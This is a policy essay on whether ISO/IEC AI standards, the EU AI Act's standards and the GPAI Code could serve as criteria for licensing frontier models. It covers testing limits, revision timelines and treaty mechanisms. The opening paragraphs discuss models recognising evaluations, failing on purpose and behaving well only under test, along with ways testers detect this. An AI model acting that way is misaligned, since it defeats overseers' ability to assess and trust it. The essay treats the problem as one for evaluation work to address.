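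How much it matters that a model recognises a test depends on what the test measures. A model cannot fake breaking into a network, so the Astra results would stand even if both models had recognised the simulation. But a model could fail on purpose, which makes a failure weaker evidence than a success. The problem is worse in tests of how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its users, because good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues warn that increasingly capable systems might undermine the accuracy of assessments, particularly when those systems work as agents.

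Testers can make a test look more like ordinary use, search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, or train it further on the task to see whether a hidden ability appears. Some of these methods require more access than entering questions and reading the answers. Ziosi and colleagues consider output-only tests insufficient for a rigorous safety assessment and cite research suggesting that such tests miss risks.

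Two states can compare results most easily if they run the same standardised test in the same way every time, but this could also make the test easier for a model to recognise. A sensible standard would fix the kind of task and its difficulty but let the authority change the details, as exam boards do every year.

### From a score to a risk

A licensing authority wants to know how likely serious harm is, and a capability test does not measure that. AISI tested the models on one network that nobody was defending, so its result does not show whether they could avoid detection on a live network. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Even with twelve successes out of twelve, the authority could not estimate the chance of a serious attack in a year without also knowing how many people would try, how many would get past the safeguards, and how many real networks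 are as easy to enter as the test network.

Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to combine test results with the rest of a risk estimate. They describe one attempt, by Rodriguez and colleagues, which divides an attack into stages, finds the ones that cost attackers most, and estimates how much AI lowers those costs. This method could use figures like AISI's median of $168 per run. But testing the AI model cannot show how many more attacks the lower costs would lead to, so that would need a separate estimate.

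### Which problems a committee can solve

Test methods are unsettled. Ziosi and colleagues note that small differences in the wording of a prompt or in the software around a model can change its score considerably. They sort the open problems of frontier risk management into three classes by cause, which is useful here because a standards committee can do much more about some of these causes than others.

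Some problems exist because scientists disagree on the answer. Ziosi and colleagues include three of the most important ones for licensing among these: how to keep tests valid and reproducible as models improve, how to infer real-world effects from test results, and how to give outside testers enough access without exposing secrets. If a committee wrote detailed requirements on these now, it would make one disputed scientific answer a condition for a licence. That could be hard to undo, because companies and assessors would have invested in the required method.

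A second class consists of areas where established risk management fits frontier AI poorly, such as the use of capability tests in risk decisions. ISO and IEC could revise their guidance to explain what a test result can contribute to these decisions, but someone would have to work that out first.

In the remaining class, people broadly agree on what to do but do not do it. They agree that testers should be independent, for example, yet Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early audits in which developers chose and paid supposedly external assessors, set the scope and could sometimes block publication. Their list of possible remedies includes pooled funding, a regulator's list of assessors with rotating assignments, and a legal right to publish critical findings. A treaty or a standard could adopt most of these without waiting for better science, but somebody would still have to enforce them.

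AISI is fairly independent by this measure, since it is part of the British government. But there are few bodies like it, and most parties to a treaty would have to rely on another state's testers or train their own.

### The case for partial standards

A committee can standardise how testers report a test for biological weapons without knowing which test is right. In 1996, a group of researchers and journal editors did something similar in medicine when they published CONSORT, a checklist for reports of clinical trials. The checklist covers matters such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and what happened to those who dropped out, but it does not specify which drugs to test or how well a drug has to work.

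A checklist for frontier AI could cover the model's exact version, the safeguards, the tools, the limits on time and computing, the scoring rule, every run including interrupted ones, any known faults in the setup, and who paid for the test. This would be a modest requirement, since AISI's account of Zero Energy already covers most of these items, including the run it lost and the setup error. Ziosi and colleagues find that public reports of safety tests often lack such detail.

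A standard could also make tests repeatable by requiring testers to keep enough records, and a working copy of the test environment, for a second team to repeat the test and compare results. Supporters of Part 8 want roughly this. The proposal describes current methods as fragmented and says model developers are among those asking for standardisation. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) gives the proposal's aim as results that others can reproduce and compare across organisations and jurisdictions.

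However, a repeatable test can still be a bad one. Northgate's 200 multiple-choice questions would give much the same score every time, and Northgate could report them in full and still miss the danger. It could then advertise its model as "tested to ISO/IEC 42119-8", which would sound more reassuring than it should. An authority should therefore not treat conformity with a reporting standard as a pass, but it should still use one, because it can reject a weak test only if it knows how the testers ran it. If a standard had required Eastmark's assessors to write "safeguards on, no tools, one afternoon" at the top of their report, Westmark would have known at once why the two results differed.

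## Revision cycles and the pace of frontier AI

A committee that began work today on a standard for reporting capability tests would probably publish it in late 2029. Mohsen Seifi, a vice president of the American standards body ASTM, warns in ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026) that AI is advancing faster than the standards infrastructure it needs. Licensing criteria based on ISO/IEC texts would be subject to the same delay, which harms some parts of a standard far more than others.

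### From proposal to publication

Under the 2026 procedural rules of ISO/IEC, a new standard normally goes through six stages.

1. Proposal. The committee votes for 12 weeks, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve, and in a committee of this size at least five must name experts to do the work.
2. Preparation. A working group writes a draft.
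3. Committee draft. Members comment for eight to 16 weeks, the group answers every comment, and the cycle repeats until the chair finds consensus. The chair can skip this stage if the experts already agree.
4. Enquiry draft. Every national body may vote, over 12 weeks.
5. Final draft. A six-week vote follows, after which nobody may make technical changes. The committee skips this vote if the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical changes.
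6. Publication, within six weeks.

The fixed periods add up to 44 weeks (12 + 8 + 12 + 6 + 6), excluding time to write the draft or answer comments. Skipping the committee draft and the final vote reduces the total to 30 weeks.

Each project also has a track, which in ISO's list of new work for April 2026 is 18, 24 or 36 months, with most projects on the longest (ISO, 2026). Two of the AI committee's proposals on the list, both about conformity assessment, have 36 months, and a third, on teams of people and machines, has 24. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final-draft stage after 36 months, unless the committee obtains its one extension of up to 12 months. Time that laboratories spend trying out a test method does not count towards the limit. A standard for testing frontier models would need such trials more than most, so it could take longer.

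The stability date replaces the old "systematic review", which took place at least every five years. For a first edition, the date is at most five years away. In the year it falls, ISO and IEC consult every national body, and the committee confirms, revises, amends or withdraws the text. The committee can confirm a text any number of times, so a standard has no maximum lifetime.

### How long ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 took

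ISO/IEC 42001 took 38 months from project approval to publication. The committee approved the project in October 2020 and had a committee draft by September 2021, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* (2021). At the end of 2022, a contributor to AI Standards Hub, a British website, posted a last call for public comments on the enquiry draft. ISO/IEC held the vote on the final draft from 6 October to 1 December 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023) and published the standard on 18 December.

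ISO/IEC 23894 took 44 months from project approval to publication. Longterm Wiki's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a saved copy of ISO's page, dates the approval to 6 June 2019 and the committee draft to 1 June 2020, four days after OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3. The enquiry draft was still to come in September 2021. ISO/IEC (2023) published the guidance on 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT became available.

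Neither standard was under revision in June 2026, according to ISO's list of the committee's projects, and a revision begun since then would still be far from publication. The working group responsible for ISO/IEC 42001 plans only an "assessment of possible revision" of its existing texts, which ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) places on a 36-month horizon. The group is also writing guidance on implementing the standard, a project that began in March 2025 according to DIN, the German standards institute, but the guidance will not change the standard's requirements.

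Both standards should come up for review by the end of 2028. If the committee then decided to revise ISO/IEC 42001 and took 36 months, the second edition would appear in late 2031, eight years after the first.

A European edition of a standard can have a much later date than its text. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) dates from 18 March 2026 but contains the text of December 2023. A law that cited it would look up to date while relying on requirements that were 27 months old when Europe adopted them. iTeh Standards gives 20 November 2025 as the start of the European enquiry, so adoption took about four months, which was possible because the text was not being rewritten. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) records that Europe had also adopted ISO/IEC 23894 with its 2023 text.

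### How far models move during one project

Benchmark scores give a rough idea of how much AI changes in the time it takes to write a standard. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) introduced a benchmark of very hard questions from many academic fields, on which the best model at the time scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude had access to tools, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but tools can hardly account for most of the 66-point rise.

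The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues published *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Dividing the length of a standards project by 22 months and by 13 months shows how many such changes would fit into it:

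| Period | Months | Changes as on Humanity's Last Exam | Changes as on the Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-month track | 24 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 36-month track | 36 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, approval to publication | 38 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| ISO/IEC 23894, approval to publication | 44 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Five years to the stability date | 60 | 2.7 | 4.6 |

Scores are capped at 100%, so a score that has risen by 66 points cannot do so again. In practice, a test that every model fails when drafting starts may be too easy to tell them apart by the time the standard is published. A committee that began in January 2025 might have proposed closer examination for any model scoring above 30% on Humanity's Last Exam. No model would have scored that high when the committee first met. By November 2026 the best model was far above 30%, and a committee on a 36-month track would still have had more than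 a year to go.

Neither benchmark measures danger, so a 16-fold rise on the Remote Labor Index does not mean 16 times the risk. Scores also tend to start near zero and then climb steeply, because people who build benchmarks choose tasks that current models fail. But dangerous abilities can appear just as abruptly, as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy network.

The committee's own plans look much further ahead. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, one working group places a "potential AGI related topic" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities) five or more years away. The committee's workload has also grown, from 24 active projects to 61 in the four years to September 2025.

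### Which parts of a standard go out of date

Some requirements in a standard from 2023 are still useful. ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to name who is responsible for conformity, which was sensible in 2020 and remains sensible for a model that can break into computer networks. Regulators still use the American quality assurance criteria for nuclear plants, which date from 1970. Requirements to keep records, investigate failures, audit the work and correct mistakes also age slowly, because they depend on how people in organisations behave, which changes much less than AI does.

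A test method goes out of date much faster. Northgate's 200 multiple-choice biology questions might have been a fair first check when most models answered them badly. Once every model gets nearly all of them right, they cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Pass marks, limits on testing time, lists of tools and compute thresholds also go out of date quickly.

The committee's revisions fit this pattern, though the evidence is thin. In June 2026 ISO marked three of its measurement documents for revision, but not ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO/IEC 23894. One of the three, a guide to evaluating the quality of AI systems, dates only from 2024, and ISO already lists a successor in preparation. However, revision can also broaden a document's scope, so it does not always mean that the text has aged. The new version of ISO/IEC TS 4213, for example, covers several kinds of task besides classification.

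ISO and IEC published their standard terms for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, in July 2022. An amendment on generative AI was still a draft in June 2026, more than three years after the release of ChatGPT, and work on a second amendment began in October 2025, according to DIN's *Information technology*. ISO/IEC 42001 cites the 2022 edition by date, so on a strict reading, new definitions will not apply to it until ISO and IEC revise the citation.

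Even a requirement about people can rest on an assumption that stops being true. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to ensure that the people doing their AI work are competent. It has no equivalent requirement for AI agents that do the same work. Such a requirement probably seemed unnecessary when the committee drafted the standard.

On the whole, the objection about slow revision has little force against ISO/IEC 42001 as it stands. The text has stayed current partly because it leaves out so much detail. In the introduction, which iTeh Standards reproduces, ISO and IEC write that it "avoids specific guidance on management processes". It also sets no thresholds that would need updating. The objection is much stronger against the tests and limits that a licence would need and the standard lacks. If the committee added them, the standard would be more useful for licensing but would need revising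 far more often.

### Faster routes and what they cost

ISO/IEC offer several ways to publish sooner. The committee had 49 participating members in September 2025. The table gives the votes in favour that each route would need if all 49 voted and no other national bodies did. The time saved is relative to the 38 weeks of voting and comment for a full standard.

| Route | Votes needed | Time saved | Consensus lost |
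|---|---|---|---|
| Full standard | 37 | None | None |
| Amendment | 37 | The 12-week proposal vote, and debate on the rest of the text | Little, though nobody can reopen the rest of the text |
| Technical specification | 33 | About 18 weeks | National bodies outside the committee have no vote, and almost a third of members can be opposed |
| Publicly available specification | 25 | About 30 weeks | Almost half of members can be opposed |
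| International workshop agreement | No national vote | All the committee's ballots | The people who attend the workshop decide |

The publicly available specification looks the most promising for test methods. The committee can use it to adopt an outside organisation's existing document through an eight-week ballot, which the chair can start without a committee vote. If AISI wrote up its method for testing hacking ability, the method could become an ISO/IEC document within months. The specification would expire after six years at most, unless the committee turned it into another type of document. Workshop agreements have the same limit. An expiry date is an advantage for a test method, although six years is too long.

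ISO and IEC allow competing technical specifications, and competing publicly available specifications, on the same subject. Eastmark and Westmark could use different official ISO/IEC tests for biological weapons and reach opposite results, so a treaty would have to specify which test to use.

Faster types of document can also take years. Several technical specifications in ISO's April 2026 list have 36-month tracks. Partial revisions can be slow too. The amendment on generative AI, for example, has to pass the same votes as a new standard once the project has begun.

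In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, took exceptional measures to speed up their standards for the EU's AI Act, which were late. They allowed a draft that passed the enquiry vote to be published without a separate final vote. This saves a few months, but national bodies lose the chance to reject changes made after the enquiry. They also had a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts before the wider working groups saw them again. This avoids many rounds of meetings, but the experts left out can only comment on a text that others have largely settled. EN 18286, a quality-management standard for the AI Act, still needed about three years from the European Commission's request to legal effect.

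How much consensus a committee can give up depends on what it is deciding. A narrow majority may be enough for a test method that specialists will replace in two years, but it would be a poor basis for a limit on how much risk of mass death other people must accept.

### Static and dynamic references over time

A treaty that named ISO/IEC 42001:2023 would keep the 2023 requirements in force until the parties changed the reference. This might not matter much for the requirements that age slowly, but the treaty could end up requiring a certificate that no accredited certifier still issued. When a new edition of a certifiable standard appears, certifiers usually give clients about three years to move to it and then stop certifying against the old one. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, replaced the 2013 edition in this way by the end of October 2025.

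A dynamic reference avoids this problem, but the criterion is still only as current as the committee keeps the standard. Between December 2023 and June 2026, static and dynamic references to ISO/IEC 42001 would have led to the same text, so parties with a dynamic reference would have given up control over future changes without yet gaining anything from it.

If the standard's second edition made the impact assessment a recommendation instead of a requirement, licence conditions in every party would weaken on the day it was published, without a vote in any parliament. Some countries' constitutions may also prevent lawmakers from giving a private body the power to change licence conditions in this way.

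The usual compromise in treaties on other subjects is to put technical rules in an annex and amend it by tacit acceptance, which means a change takes effect unless enough parties object by a deadline. The main treaty on ship safety, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, works this way. Under its 1960 version, two-thirds of the parties had to accept an amendment expressly, and several sets of amendments never took effect because too few governments acted on them. Since the 1974 version, most technical amendments take effect unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A party that objects is not bound by the amendment. The fastest amendments take effect 18 months after adoption.

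The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, goes further. If consensus fails, its parties can tighten the limits on an already controlled chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The decision normally binds every party six months after notification, including those that voted against it. States might be reluctant to accept such a rule for AI licensing criteria.

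An AI treaty could apply tacit acceptance to ISO/IEC standards. An annex would name a dated edition, and a new edition would replace it unless, say, a third of the parties objected within six months. The parties would always know which text applied, and they could refuse an edition that weakened the impact assessment. The annex could also give each reference an expiry date to force a review. The parties would then need a rule for what applies if they cannot agree on a replacement.

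Tacit acceptance would still be too slow for test methods if it took 18 months, since the entire rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index took less time than that. It suits decisions about new editions and risk limits, which need the parties' authority. For details such as the number of runs or the tools a model may use, the parties would have to let a technical body make changes within weeks, inside bounds fixed in the annex.

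## How EU law judged ISO/IEC 42001

In the European Union, private committees already write technical rules for products, and a public authority decides which edition has legal effect. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, gave EU officials a reason to ask whether the ISO/IEC standards on AI could have legal effect in the same way. They examined the question more fully than any other authority has, and concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve this purpose as it stood.

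### How a standard gains legal effect

EU product laws usually state the required result and leave the technical detail to standards. The law on toys, for example, requires toys for children under three to be free of choking hazards. A European standard turns this into a test with a small cylinder, roughly the size of a young child's throat. Neither the toy nor any piece that breaks off may fit entirely inside it.

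The toy standard is a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Following it gives a manufacturer a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it does not. Manufacturers can use other methods, but this takes more work. *prEN 18286* (2025), a CEN-CENELEC draft standard for the AI Act, requires companies that use other methods to justify them and produce evidence for each requirement.

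A standard creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, so CEN's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard did not create one. The presumption ends if the Commission withdraws the citation. The citation names a particular edition, so a committee cannot change a company's legal position just by publishing a new one.

### The objections to the ISO/IEC standards

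The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards*, a set of slides from May 2024, names ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 and lists where they depart from the Act. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a policy brief published later that year by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, sets out the objections more fully. The brief gives its authors' views and is not an official position. Both presenters of the slides also worked on the brief, so the two documents are not independent.

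One objection is that ISO/IEC standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. This is a fair criticism of ISO/IEC 23894, which takes its definition of risk from ISO 31000. It is less fair to ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an impact assessment, though the organisation still decides how much the impacts matter.

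The JRC also objects that the standards cover organisations, whereas the Act regulates AI systems. If a company sells software that ranks job applicants, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks whether the company has a procedure for testing its software, while the Act requires the product itself to be accurate and to allow human oversight. This objection is the most damaging to ISO/IEC 42001 because better auditing would not resolve it.

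A further objection is that a document containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity, since it has no requirements to conform to. This rules out ISO/IEC 23894 but not ISO/IEC 42001. However, the JRC also wants criteria precise enough to verify and warns against standards with many abstract or open requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 has many such requirements.

The JRC does not ask for everything a frontier licence would need. It accepts that a standard may be unable to set accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system, and would settle for rules that make providers show that their own thresholds are appropriate. It also regards ISO's general rules on conformity assessment as a usable basis for European work, and thinks a new European standard could refer to some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001.

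### How Europe wrote EN 18286

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects in May 2023, before ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001. The European committee could have adopted international standards where they fitted, but for quality management it wrote its own, EN 18286. The work was slow, and the JRC reports that members often struggled to agree on what new projects should cover.

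A draft of the standard went out for comment in October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the approval to June 2026, while Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, gives 12 July as the adoption date. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, about 41 months after requesting it.

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them that July, partly because the standards were late. They now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

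The EU wrote its own standard but still faced arguments about who writes such rules. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asks the Commission to improve transparency at the bodies that develop AI standards. The Ombudsman says the complainant had earlier questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on their AI committee. A treaty that gave legal effect to ISO/IEC texts could draw similar complaints.

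### Article 17, row by row

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. *EN 18286*, a presentation by Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) for the British standards body BSI, compares six of the article's requirements with ISO 9001, the general quality standard, and with ISO/IEC 42001.

| Article 17 demands | ISO 9001 offers | ISO/IEC 42001 offers |
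|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment | Nothing | Nothing |
| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | General rules on making products | Requirements for the process, with optional controls |
| Systems and procedures for managing data | Nothing | Optional controls in Annex A |
| Monitoring of systems after sale | Nothing | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
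| Reports of serious incidents | Nothing | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities and assessors | Nothing | Nothing |

The compliance strategy is a plan for showing that each system meets the law. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to commit to meeting applicable requirements, but it does not require such a plan.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires processes for design and testing but, unlike Article 17, does not tie that work to individual systems. It is also weaker on data because a company can leave out the Annex A controls if it justifies doing so, which Article 17 does not allow.

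BSI judges ISO/IEC 42001 a little harshly on monitoring. The standard requires a company to evaluate its management system, and the comparison omits Annex A's control on monitoring AI systems in operation, although that control is optional too.

"Nothing" is also too strong for serious incidents, because Annex A includes controls on external reporting and on telling users about incidents. But the standard doesn't require organizations to report incidents to a public authority by a deadline. The final row has a similar explanation, since ISO and IEC wrote a voluntary standard for use in any country and had no particular authority to name.

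BSI sells certification, and it earns more if clients with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate conclude that they need another. Its presentation dates from 21 July 2026, before EN 18286 was published, so some details may have changed. It also covers only six of the 13 elements in Article 17, leaving out resources, record-keeping and accountability, where ISO/IEC 42001 does much better. ISO/IEC 42001 still falls short on the elements that BSI did compare, which anyone can check against the two texts.

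### What Europe kept from ISO/IEC 42001

Naderi and colleagues find that the two standards overlap heavily on scope, documents, management responsibility, planning, support and performance evaluation. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 would therefore already have much of the necessary organisation in place.

In the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC mark the passages on leadership, policy, objectives and corrective action as modified from ISO/IEC 42001, and one on documenting failures as identical to it. The draft is weaker than ISO/IEC 42001 in at least one place. ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control on letting staff report concerns, which applies unless the company justifies leaving it out. Under the European draft, a provider "can" set up such a process but does not have to.

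EN 18286 differs most from ISO/IEC 42001 in the purpose of its management system. It defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and it ties the system's scope to a set of AI systems. Both standards let a provider leave a product out of scope, but the Act prohibits providers from selling a high-risk product without a quality management system.

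The Act also gives some assessors more duties than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has. A notified body is an independent assessor that a member state has designated to check products against EU law. If it examines a high-risk system and finds the provider's tests unsatisfactory, it must carry out adequate tests itself. Northgate's auditor had no such duty. However, many providers of high-risk systems are allowed to assess their own products instead of using a notified body.

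### The draft standard on risk management

Europe is also replacing ISO/IEC 23894, at least for this purpose. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from May known as prEN 18228, contains requirements as well as guidance. It takes the same harm-based view of risk as ISO/IEC Guide 51 and expressly excludes managing risks to organisations themselves. Under the draft, Northgate's income from drug companies would no longer be a reason to treat the danger as an "opportunity".

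The draft has a chapter on testing, covering test plans, tests in real-world conditions and reports. It also ranks risk controls. Article 9 of the Act, which the draft supports, ranks them much as Guide 51 does, with safer design first. ISO/IEC 23894 does not rank them.

The two documents are closer on acceptable risk, the question that matters most for a licence. The European draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, so Calder and Northgate could still choose different limits. Northgate might have more trouble defending its choice, because an annex deals with the objective evidence behind such criteria. The Act also requires providers to define metrics and thresholds before they test, which makes it harder to change the pass mark afterwards.

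The draft is not final. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition, was open for public comment until 11 November 2026.

The draft's definition of "state of the art" would also cause difficulty if a treaty borrowed the text for frontier AI. The draft defines the term as generally accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. That is sensible for a tool that ranks job applicants, but there may not yet be any accepted practice for a model with abilities that no earlier model had.

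### Why the verdict does not settle the frontier case

EN 18286 is itself a management standard. By creating it, the EU accepted that a law can rely on such a standard, as long as the standard serves the law's aims and the law sets separate requirements for the product. Accordingly, under the October 2025 draft, a provider is presumed to meet the risk management element of Article 17 only if it also has a risk management system that complies with Article 9.

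The standard is also for a different group of companies, mainly those that supply high-risk AI systems, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* gives critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement as examples of high-risk uses. If a company used Northgate's model to build a tool for ranking job applicants, the tool would be high-risk and its provider would need a quality management system. The same model sold as a general assistant would not fall under these rules merely because it could help someone make a virus.

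Northgate could adopt EN 18286 voluntarily, but it would gain less than a high-risk provider. A certificate of quality does not establish much if "quality" means meeting legal requirements that do not apply to the company. BSI's presenters estimate that an auditor could fully assess about 47% of the clauses for a provider outside the high-risk category. Another 37% would need reinterpretation, and the remaining 16% or so, which form the regulatory core, would lose their content.

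The EU's experience is therefore good evidence that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves gaps when a law regulates products. It is weaker evidence about what should replace ISO/IEC 42001 for frontier models, because neither EN 18286 nor prEN 18228 was written to address that question.

### The Code of Practice for frontier models

A different part of the Act, on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

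The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments and goes well beyond ISO/IEC 42001.

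Every signatory to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. ISO/IEC 42001 has no list of dangers that every organization must consider.

Signatories must also test the model itself, with enough effort to draw out its abilities. The Code gives at least 20 working days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations, whereas Eastmark's assessors spent a single afternoon. Multiple-choice questions are one possible method, but the testing as a whole must be rigorous, so Northgate's 200 questions would be difficult to defend. In most cases, outside evaluators must also test the model. It was unclear enough who is qualified to do this that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, held a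 workshop on the question. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the workshop's report.

The Code then connects test results to decisions. A signatory defines risk tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It decides whether the risk is acceptable and may not go ahead while the risk is unacceptable. Northgate would break the Code if it released its model despite judging the risk unacceptable, but it would have written the tiers and the criteria itself.

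Finally, the Code gives a public authority information to examine. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time of release. They also report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and impose fines. But a developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so this is not a licensing system.

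Some of the Code resembles ISO/IEC 42001. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the eighth commitment, under which signatories assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. Signatories must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 would already have assigned roles and resources, though not necessarily those the Code requires. The report identifies the division of responsibilities as the part most in need of clarification and offers a checklist for it, based on practice in other safety-critical industries.

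### A standard that nobody has yet requested

None of the Code's commitments depends on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and signing the Code does not create a presumption of conformity. The Code describes adherence as a way to demonstrate compliance, but not as conclusive evidence of it. Under Article 55 of the Act, providers may rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is published.

Lawmakers clearly expected a standard for general-purpose models, since the AI Act's article on harmonised standards covers them as well as high-risk systems (Art. 40, ai-act-law.eu). But the 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC left out the duties for general-purpose models, according to the JRC. *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission wanted to try out the Code before starting work on standards, which could leave companies without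 legal certainty until at least 2030.

The Commission does not appear to have requested a standard for these models by late 2026. If it did so in January 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286, the standard would gain legal effect around June 2030. Waiting leaves developers without a presumption of conformity, but it lets the Commission see which parts of the Code work before a committee turns them into requirements. Bertuzzi notes that advances in the technology could make the eventual standards less relevant.

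## What part the standards could play in a licence

The EU asked whether following ISO/IEC 42001 should count as evidence that a product is legal, and decided that it should not. A treaty on frontier AI could still use the standard in other ways. It might have any of four roles:

1. Sufficient criterion. A developer that holds a certificate gets the licence.
2. Necessary condition. The authority refuses any developer without a certificate, but a certified developer must still meet the other criteria.
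3. Evidence that shifts the burden of proof. The authority presumes that a certified developer meets a particular criterion, and needs evidence to the contrary before it can refuse on that ground.
4. Shared vocabulary and audit practice. The certificate has no legal effect, but the treaty's drafters borrow the standard's terms and the authority's assessors borrow its audit methods.

Northgate's case rules out using the standards as a sufficient criterion, because an authority that required only a certificate would have had to license Northgate's dangerous model. The other roles are harder to judge because each depends on what else the treaty requires.

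### Shifting the burden of proof

An applicant for a licence normally has to prove that it meets the criteria. Reversing the burden of proof saves work when an outside assessor has already checked whether the applicant meets a criterion, and it does little harm if the authority can easily find out when the assessor was wrong.

Auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 check things such as whether a developer has named the managers responsible for its AI work, and an official who doubted the certificate could ask to see the appointments. The auditors do not check whether a model is dangerous. The developer holds most of the evidence on that, and gathering more takes time. AISI needed five months just to build the network for its Zero Energy test. If a treaty presumed that a certified developer's model was safe and gave the licensing authority 30 days to object, the authority would often run out of time and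 have to grant the licence.

A presumption should therefore cover only the management criteria, and only the activities within the certificate's scope. The authority should also be able to set the presumption aside on modest evidence, such as a credible complaint from an employee, because a company can deceive its auditors for years, as PIP did.

### State laws that refer to standards

Colorado's legislature wrote ISO/IEC 42001 into a law but later removed the reference. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) addressed discrimination by AI systems that influence decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It required a company using such a system to run a risk management programme that was "reasonable considering" ISO/IEC 42001, an AI risk framework from NIST, or an equivalent. The standard was a benchmark for judging whether the programme was good enough, and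 the company did not need a certificate.

The 2024 law also gave a company sued by the attorney general a defence if it could show that it had found and cured the violation itself and was "otherwise in compliance with" both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with another recognised framework at least as strict as the law. The company had to prove all this, whereas under an EU harmonised standard the burden falls on the authorities. The wording was also awkward, because the NIST framework is voluntary guidance and has no requirements to comply with.

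Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI law on 14 May 2026, and Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) confirms that the 2024 law will not take effect. The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the compulsory risk management programmes, which LawFuel describes as aligned to the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. It instead requires developers to document their systems, and companies that use them to notify consumers and offer human review of adverse decisions. These duties are not tied to any AI standard. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), they begin on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays them.

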